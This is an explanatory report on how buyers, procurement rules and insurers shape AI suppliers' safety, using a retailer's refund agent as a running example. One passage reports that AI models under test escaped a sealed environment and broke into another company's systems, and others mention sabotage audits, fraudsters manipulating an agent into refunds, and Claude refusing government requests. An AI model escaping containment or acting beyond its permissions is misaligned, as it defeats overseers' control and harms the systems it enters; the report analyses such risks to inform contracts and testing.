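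Many of these forms are public, and suppliers told the researchers that they saw the forms as a chance to advertise. Suppliers might tell a private buyer more under a confidentiality agreement. Some buyers also followed up on vague answers, and the retailer could do the same. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The retailer should ask who wrote the test and what counted as correct, because its agent would cost more than the staff if over 4% of conversations went materially wrong.

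### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the controls a supplier uses to protect customers' data and keep its systems working. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The retailer could learn from a good Type 2 report whether the developer promptly removes former employees' access, which affects the chance of a leak, but not how often the agent misstates the returns policy.

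The buyer is supposed to read a SOC 2 report and decide whether the controls are good enough. The report isn't a certification, though buyers often call it one, as the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains. Judging the controls is hard if the accountant has barely looked at the company. In the journal's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants complain that software vendors promise reports within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes reports that are "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the cheap auditors, but the profession's body, the AICPA, shares the concern. According to the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an accountant who uses identical risk assessments, samples and tests for different clients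 breaks professional standards. The AICPA advises reviewers who suspect this to compare about five of the accountant's reports. The retailer will normally have only one, so it can't easily make the same check.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the compliance software company Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and sending customers to auditors who approved whatever they received, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recounts. The original post, deepdelver's *Delve*, describes companies becoming compliant by clicking "save" on pre-filled forms. The accusations are unproven, and Delve disputes them, saying its reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. Even if Delve is right, buyers can't tell a careful report from a careless one by its wording.

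### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with annual audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and, where a system could seriously affect people, the possible effects on them.

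A certificate means that auditors found a documented process for identifying and treating these risks, not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes that the standard doesn't certify the security of a system in use, and proposes adding a separate security assessment.

Suppose the developer's rules require a committee to review the risks of every release. The auditor picks ten releases and finds signed minutes for all of them. At one meeting, the committee heard that fraudsters could talk the agent into paying refunds, recorded the risk as acceptable, and approved the release. The minutes are accurate and the developer followed its process, so it may well deserve its certificate, but the retailer would still lose money to the fraudsters. Under the standard, what counts as an unacceptable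 risk depends largely on the organisation's circumstances, its contracts and the law, and a developer that doesn't pay for the refunds may find the risk easy to accept.

The certificate is still useful, because a developer with a process has probably looked for faults that a developer without one would miss. But the retailer should also ask to see the risk assessment for the agent it is buying, because in this example the refunds would appear there and not on the certificate.

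### A contract term that can be tested

Buyers often ask for "human oversight" and leave the supplier to decide what it means. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public buyers rarely turn such principles into explicit requirements. Private buyers can easily make the same mistake. On one of the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, a supplier said it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer would still need to know who the reviewers are and whether they can stop anything.

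Qadar AI, another vendor, publishes sample answers to the AI section of a security questionnaire. In the answer about records, the supplier promises to log who made each request, when, with which model, and whether the system allowed it, and to record human approval for high-risk actions. The supplier should support this with a sample log and proof that it holds the records itself, in case the model provider deletes them.

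This answer is a good start for the engineer who fears unauthorised refunds, but it only promises a record. An agent that paid out first and logged the missing approval afterwards would satisfy it. The retailer could turn the answer into a stricter contract term:

> The agent may not pay a refund or reveal personal data until an authorised employee has approved that particular action. The payment and customer-record systems must block any action without a matching approval. The developer must log every attempt, including blocked ones, and give the retailer the log on request.

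The retailer can test the first sentence by matching every refund in its bank records to an earlier approval. A single refund without one is a breach, so nobody has to argue about whether the agent is "safe". The retailer can test the second sentence by having people make 1,000 attempts to get a refund without approval from a copy of the system. If every attempt fails, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. If fraudsters made 2,000 such attempts a year, about six could still get through, and fraudsters might also use methods the testers didn't try.

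The second sentence matters more than the first because the payment system can refuse an unapproved refund whatever the model does. A limit that is only in the agent's instructions works only as long as the model follows them. The retailer would also have to check its own employees, since an approval proves only that somebody clicked a button. It could add 100 deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve.

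Other terms deal with different parts of the engineer's concern.

| Term | What the retailer could demand | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Service level | A limit on wrong answers in a monthly sample of 2,000 conversations | A leak that happens once in 50 years |
| Audit right | An outside examiner may test the agent and read its logs | Anything that goes wrong if the retailer never sends an examiner |
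| Incident notice | The developer reports unauthorised actions within 48 hours, including those at other customers | Incidents the developer hasn't noticed |
| Data terms | The developer deletes conversations after 30 days and doesn't train models on them | A theft within the 30 days |

A service level needs a margin for chance. If the true error rate is the promised 0.5%, a monthly sample of 2,000 conversations will contain ten errors on average, but more than ten in about five months out of 12. If every month above ten errors triggered a penalty, a developer that met the promised rate would still pay in those months. If the penalty starts at 17 errors, that developer will pay about once in three years, while one whose error rate has doubled to 1% will pay in roughly three months out of four.

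### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

A large bank has more power to insist on such terms than a retailer does. On April 26, 2025, JPMorgan Chase's head of information security, Patrick Opet (2025), published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* about software as a service, which suppliers run on their own computers and customers use over the internet. Opet wrote that competition was pushing suppliers to release features quickly at the expense of security, and that the bank had needed to cut off certain suppliers after incidents in the previous three years. One of his examples was an AI service that organises calendars by reading a company's email, because hackers who compromised the service could read the email too.

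Opet asked suppliers for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their controls work and said annual compliance checks were not enough. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate alone would not satisfy him. He also urged other customers to reject risky connections between their own systems and suppliers' products until something better was available.

The clearest result so far is another list of controls, a framework that the Cloud Security Alliance released in September 2025. It sets out 41 security controls that customers should be able to use in a supplier's product. The MSSP Alert article *New CSA Framework Aims to Close Gaps in SaaS Security* presents it as an answer to Opet. Jonathan Villa of GuidePoint Security, which helped to develop it, says buyers had been examining the supplier's organisation when they needed to examine the product. At least one supplier, the database company MongoDB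 (2025), also took part.

It is less clear that suppliers changed their products. In April 2026, a year after the letter, *Standardizing the SaaS Ecosystem* (de Haan, 2026) still urged suppliers to build in the controls and buyers to demand them, and gave no figures for how many had done so. De Haan also traces the framework to the burden of securing many different products, so the industry might have written it without Opet's letter. Better evidence would be suppliers changing their default settings, or the bank dropping a supplier that refused to change them.

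### What buyers say decides a purchase

In surveys, buyers say they care a great deal about security. In November 2025, the consulting firm EY (2026) asked 1,590 enterprises in 25 countries about technology and telecoms suppliers. Security ranked above cost and performance, according to Quinn's *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY*. EY sells advice on security, and the survey covered much more than AI. The technology research firm Futurum asked specifically about AI suppliers. Expertise came first at 52%, followed by data handling and privacy at 51% and price at 45%.

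A manager can put security first in a survey without giving anything up. She may then pick the cheapest of three suppliers that each have a SOC 2 report, and feel that she has been consistent. Conjoint studies avoid this problem by making people choose between imaginary products that differ in several ways, including price. Suppose buyers were equally likely to choose either an agent that costs $1.1 million and gets 1% of conversations wrong or one that costs $1.2 million and gets 0.5% wrong. They would then value halving the error rate at $100,000. Halving it would save the retailer $200,000 a year in corrections, so a retailer that chose like these buyers would be spending too little on reliability.

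The recent survey that comes closest to addressing this is described in Perspective AI's *The $2.3 Billion Disconnect* (2025). A software vendor asked 43 company buyers whether they would accept 10% less accuracy for 20% faster integration, and 32 refused. The sample is tiny, the question leaves out price, and it is unclear what 10% less accuracy means. If it means a drop from 99.5% of answers correct to about 90%, it's surprising that 11 buyers didn't refuse.

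Suppliers don't seem to feel much pressure from buyers over safety. In *AI Vendor Race*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) reports that chief executives of technology companies rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent strategic priorities. These executives may think their products are already secure enough, but they would probably rank it higher if they were losing many sales over it. Lee advises sellers to improve safeguards as a way to close sales faster.

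Many purchases also don't follow an orderly process in which a security review could change the outcome. Gartner (2026) found that 68% of teams buying technology had unhealthy conflict, and a Gartner analyst said the most urgent cause was unplanned purchases, often urged by a board or chief executive. If the retailer's chief executive has already announced the agent, the engineer's questions will sound like an objection to that decision.

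Buyers' actions are better evidence than their statements. In Forrester's survey, most buyers paid for a trial, and *Amid the ‘SaaSpocalypse,’ CIOs and CTOs take a harder line* (Kell, 2026) describes a technology chief who refuses to sign AI contracts for longer than a year. Both practices also protect a company from overpaying for a product that will soon be out of date, so they don't show that buyers put safety first. But they do give the retailer a chance to leave an unreliable supplier, provided it has counted the agent's errors in the meantime.

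### Do buyers act on reliability figures?

Reliability ought to be the easiest safety concern to sell, because the buyer pays for many of the errors itself and public figures are available. In autumn 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

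These percentages leave out every question the model answers correctly, so Astra does not get 59% of all questions wrong. A buyer also needs to know how many questions the model answers correctly. The next table applies the highest and lowest guessing rates to three imaginary agents, with invented figures for how much each one knows. As before, a wrong answer costs the retailer $40. An agent that admits it doesn't know passes the question to an employee, which costs $3.

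| Per 1,000 questions | Answered correctly | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Passed to staff | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 900 | 59% | 59 | 41 | $2,483 |
| Agent B | 900 | 4% | 4 | 96 | $448 |
| Agent C | 500 | 4% | 20 | 480 | $2,240 |

If two agents know the same amount, the one that guesses less is far cheaper. But a retailer that compared A with C would find almost no difference in cost, and might choose A because customers don't like waiting for an employee. Its customers would then get about three times as many wrong answers as with C.

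The retailer's agent might also behave differently from the tested model because it would have access to the returns policy. The published figures are a reason to test the cautious model first, but the retailer would learn more from a test on a few thousand of its own customers' questions.

It is unclear whether companies choose models this way. Astra came second in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking wouldn't know that it guesses so often. Total sales wouldn't answer the question, because a company that wants ideas for advertisements may reasonably not care about guessing. A better test would be whether companies for which errors are expensive, such as banks, choose cautious models more often than advertising agencies do.

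### Outside assessors

Few buyers can examine a leading AI model for themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to do it for them, with access to information that developers keep private. Buyers could then rely on a shared assessment and cite it in court as evidence that they had taken care. Careful developers would benefit too, because careless competitors can currently make the same claims at lower cost. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they would gain from more demand for audits.

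Researchers found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and that assessments were one-off. Access has since improved at two developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

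This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, but most of it will probably be about things the retailer isn't asking about. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits of this kind. A finding about sabotage could matter to the retailer if it showed that a model tends to get around restrictions, but it wouldn't show whether the retailer has given its agent access to too many customer records. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that only build on other companies' models, and say those companies need separate assessments.

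Brundage and colleagues warn that even accurate findings from assessors may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. The retailer's contract could require the developer to give notice before switching to a new model. The retailer could then repeat its 1,000 attempted refunds each time.

### Can markets govern AI?

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) think buyers could do much of what people usually expect of regulators. They argue that companies hesitate to adopt AI because they can't tell how risky it is. If developers disclosed risks in a standard form, buyers, insurers, auditors and investors could compare those risks. Safer developers would win more contracts and raise money more easily, and their competitors would have to improve to keep up. As precedents, they cite Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules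 influence working conditions and environmental practices at their suppliers. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

They express a company's view of a risky purchase with the formula

E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes variation. This improves on a simple expected loss, because it gives a cautious company an extra reason to avoid rare disasters. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the retailer bears the whole cost of a $10 million leak. By cutting the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, the reviewers lower the standard deviation from about $1.4 million to just under $1 million. That is worth roughly $200,000 a year to the retailer, on top of the $80,000 the reviewers save on average.

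But the formula normally counts only the company's own returns, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. If customers bear nine-tenths of the cost of a leak, the value of the reduced variation drops to about $20,000. That is still enough to justify hiring the reviewers, who would otherwise leave the retailer $10,000 worse off. They also note that λ is low when people are excited about AI. If λ fell to 0.25, the reviewers would only break even, and buyers would be least careful when they were adopting AI fastest.

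Tomei and colleagues' case studies are weaker than their theory. They treat it as a success for auditing that Zoom, the video-call company, hired outside security firms after its weaknesses attracted attention during the pandemic. The audits may well have made Zoom safer, but the company was also under pressure from the US Federal Trade Commission, which accused it of misleading users about its encryption and settled with it in November 2020. In another case, investors pressed the oil company BP to change after the Deepwater Horizon spill had released 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

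The plan depends most on disclosure. Tomei and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which companies look responsible without changing much, and they expect standard measures to prevent it. SOC 2 is a discouraging precedent, because it already has professional standards and accountants still complain that its reports are interchangeable. The local governments' form was also standard, yet more than half of the suppliers gave no performance results. A better form would make the answers easier to compare, but suppliers could keep leaving out their results until enough buyers refused to sign without them.

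## What happens when governments use their buying power?

A government may be large enough to make suppliers answer a question even if no other buyer asks it. The US federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts of all kinds. It publishes many of its contract terms, so suppliers can prepare for them and other buyers can copy them. It can also choose to pay to protect people outside the transaction, whom a private buyer has little financial reason to consider.

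A new government may change the purchasing rules it inherits. In March 2024, the Biden administration issued rules for the government's use of AI, and later that year it issued rules for buying it. JD Supra reports that the Trump administration replaced the rules on use in April 2025. It also rewrote the rules on buying to fit a policy of American "global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

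### American rules for buying AI

Both replacements came from Russell Vought, who runs the White House's Office of Management and Budget. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI promptly and at a sensible cost. It also required their contracts to stop vendors from training commercial models on an agency's private data without its consent.

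The companion memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must make sure humans can intervene, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and pause or stop any system that doesn't comply. If the retailer were a federal agency and its refund decisions counted as high-impact, the customer with the kettle could appeal.

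These duties fall on the agency, so a vendor only has to do what the agency writes into the contract. The agency also checks its own compliance, even though it may badly want to keep using the system. It can waive the requirements, but it must publish the waiver and its reasons, so outsiders can at least object. A vendor whose system falls short can lose the work, but the memos don't provide for fines.

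Governments can also use their contracts to pursue aims other than safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if they are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. If a vendor breaks contract terms that require this and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can charge it for removing the model. Another president could use the same power to require safety tests or to drop such a requirement.

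In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, proposed more detailed terms. According to Fox Rothschild (2026), its draft clause of March 6, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave vendors six main duties, starting with disclosing any AI they use to carry out a contract. The clause would have overridden the vendor's own terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). It would also have let the government use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", so a vendor could not have forbidden a lawful use it considered unsafe.

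GSA then postponed the clause and gave the public more time to comment, GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports. In June it proposed a narrower version, mostly about how vendors handle government data in large language models. This version would still impose substantial obligations, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). But GSA retreated from the broad licence, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out. The new version also caps what a vendor could owe for removing its system. Before ending a contract over a breach, the government would have to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem. These changes suggest that even a buyer as large as GSA has to bargain. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, according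 to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

### Europe's model clauses

The European Union offers public buyers ready-made clauses to attach to their contracts for AI systems. Procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter set for other systems. The full set requires suppliers to manage risks, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, meet agreed levels of accuracy and security, and correct faults. The public body can audit the supplier to check compliance.

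The clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment and liability to the main contract. So the cost of a breach depends on what each buyer negotiates, and a small town will probably get weaker terms than a national health service. Private buyers can use the clauses too. The retailer's engineer could copy those on logs and human oversight for free, then add her own term forbidding unapproved refunds.

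### A security rule that lasted less than two years

American software rules show how quickly a purchasing requirement can disappear. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many federal agencies used. The government responded by requiring suppliers to sign a standard form attesting that they developed their software securely. Agencies needed the form before they could use certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), and the process took effect across the government in 2024 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Suppliers assessed themselves, though a knowingly false statement could be a crime.

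*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended the requirement on January 23, 2026. Each agency must now choose its own way of checking suppliers, and may still ask for the form. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* quotes Vought's objection that the process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. SC Media criticised the change for leaving suppliers unsure how to show that their software is secure.

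Vought had a point about the evidence, because the number of signed forms doesn't measure whether software became safer. A useful test would compare serious flaws in federal suppliers' products before and after 2024 with flaws in similar products that agencies didn't buy. But Vought's replacement policy is equally unproven, and it will be harder to study because each agency can ask for something different.

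The rule's short life also matters to companies deciding whether to comply with the next one. Suppose a software company must spend $3 million to improve its development process, and the improvement earns it an extra $1 million a year from federal sales that less careful competitors can't make. It recovers the money only if the rule lasts at least three years. A company that expects the rule to disappear after the next election will do as little as it can to qualify.

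### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In all these cases, the government either asked suppliers for more safety or stopped asking. But in 2026 it penalised a supplier for insisting on its own safety terms.

American defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions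 but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made part of his case in the buyer's terms, telling the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also objected on ethical grounds, because it thought a promise to stay within the law was not enough when existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. It also thought that giving up the limits would betray the company's purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

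Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, it is easy to see why the military refused, because a commander might have only minutes to decide and the company might say no.

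Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, so the department evidently did have another supplier available.

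The formal designations followed on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued twice because the department had used two laws, and challenges to each go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the lawsuit against Workday, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department.

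| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | A 2018 law on technology supply chains |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main finding about Claude | Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model the department is using | Claude's built-in limits had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
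| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Whether the process was fair | No, because Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, because the department gave prompt notice and then a chance to respond |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 law did not require the department to show that Anthropic was an adversary, but it describes the risk as sabotage, malicious changes, data theft or other manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that this did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that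 the majority relied on a dictionary for key points and that Congress had other threats in mind.

The courts also read the facts differently. The majority thought it was enough that the department could not be sure Claude would do what it needed. Claude had refused some government requests, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. Lin gave more weight to Anthropic's side of similar events. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin also noted that before the department acted, Amodei had told it he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

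Like the retailer, the department had a reasonable worry about reliability, because neither can look inside the model and see how the next version will behave. The department eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into an update, although the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Its remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company, and in its own memo it based much of that distrust on what Anthropic had told the press.

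Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for the designation, because Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

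Both rulings stood in November 2026, so the department could keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the 2018 law but could not enforce Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's wider ban or the other designation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive.

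### How a penalty reaches other customers

Only a small part of the department's power over Anthropic came from its own purchases. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. The company had an interest in a high estimate, but more than 100 businesses did contact it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

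Some customers may avoid Anthropic even where the law lets them use it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation it was reviewing would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for the military. After the September ruling, though, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that makes most of its money from the Pentagon might do so just to avoid a dispute.

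Private buyers usually can't do this much damage. If the retailer dislikes a developer's limits, it can buy a different agent, but the developer's other customers have little reason to care. A government, by contrast, can make keeping a safety term cost the developer far more than the sale at stake.

Other developers could face the same problem, because the appeals court relied partly on limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, and developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk. A developer that wants to avoid this problem could remove its limits or avoid talking about them. Not talking about them would also be worse for the military, which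 would then learn what the model refuses to do only when somebody needed it done.

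## Will insurers cover AI, and on what conditions?

The retailer's engineer planned to tell the risk manager that the company's insurance would not pay for the agent's mistakes. Until recently she would have struggled to prove it, because most business policies did not mention AI. Such policies may cover AI losses simply because the wording does not mention them, which is called silent cover. Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) describes the same problem with hacking about 20 years ago. Ordinary policies turned out to cover data breaches that nobody had priced, so insurers wrote exclusions and sold cyber insurance separately.

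Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent cover", meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that it is concentrated in cyber, general liability, directors' and officers', and technology errors policies. The company behind the estimate, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and gains if businesses distrust their existing policies. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a think tank's review also found most insurers silent on AI.

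A policy that doesn't mention AI may still not cover losses caused by an AI agent. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, a review written after the incident advised heads of security to check how their policies define "user". If the word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does by itself. The retailer's risk manager could ask the insurer now, in writing, whether it would pay if the agent revealed 400,000 order histories without a hacker's involvement.

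### What the new exclusions remove

Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property, or causes "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Since January 2026 ISO has offered insurers an optional form that excludes all three when they arise out of generative AI. One narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another excludes only injury and damage from products and finished work.

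The broadest ISO exclusion removes less of the retailer's coverage than the risk manager might fear. A customer who loses money on a sofa has not suffered an injury or property damage, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid anyway. Insurers also began excluding data breaches from these policies years ago. The exclusion would matter if the agent told a customer to clean her kettle while it was plugged in and she was badly hurt. The engineer should find out what the retailer's cyber and professional liability policies cover before worrying about the ISO form.

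ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Lyons gives the example of a factory vision system that passes a run of defective products. The system only sorts products, but an insurer could call its decision a "response". The words "arising out of" may cause even more arguments. A builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate, even if people did the rest of the job.

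The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If a client sues over an employee's bad advice and alleges that it came from a chatbot, the insurer could invoke the exclusion even if the allegation is false. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), who represent policyholders, quote similar wording from other insurers in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. Policyholders will want courts to read such exclusions narrowly, and there is no leading case yet.

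These exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, so no company gets a discount for hiring reviewers. They may still make some companies more careful, as Abraham and Schwarcz would expect, because a company without insurance pays for its own mistakes. But an injured customer may be worse off if the company is too small to pay her.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

An insurer usually has to file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, whereas there had been none a year earlier.

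These figures count filing records, not policies, despite the headline of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). ISO published six forms, so if each form in each state makes one record, an insurer that filed them all in 49 states and the District of Columbia would account for 300 records. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed for exclusions by April, though AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a Claims Journal article republished by Carrier Management.

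The same caution applies to an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An approved exclusion affects a customer only when an insurer puts it into her policy, usually at renewal. The percentage is also of little use for judging surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks and generally don't need state approval for their wording, and some of which were already using AI exclusions.

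Insurers have reasons not to use approved AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Claims Journal that broad exclusions could make policies less attractive, since most businesses now use AI. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Others may cover it up to a sub-limit, so that a policy with a $10 million limit pays, for example, at most $500,000 for AI losses.

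Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* suggests that AI exclusions reached excess policies first. Large companies often buy these policies to pay out once their primary policy is exhausted. Suppose the retailer has $10 million of primary cover for leaks and $40 million of excess cover, and only the excess policy excludes AI. Its insurance would still cover the $10 million leak in full, but the retailer would have to pay $40 million itself after the worst leak.

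CSIS also uses a table to illustrate insurers' retreat from covering AI. The table compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of policy, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, which predates ISO's exclusions. Many of the combinations would also be excluded even without AI. For example, nobody expects an employment policy to cover patent infringement.

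Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, says most businesses have not bought AI policies. Hinton (2026) adds in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* that many have lost AI cover anyway. That is plausible, but the filing records can't confirm it, though a survey of brokers could if it counted exclusions in renewed policies.

### Is generative AI insurable?

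Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria for insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a Geneva Association report, applies them to generative AI. It rates three as violated under traditional models: the maximum loss, the average loss and the information gap between insurer and customer.

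| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Difficulty with generative AI | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
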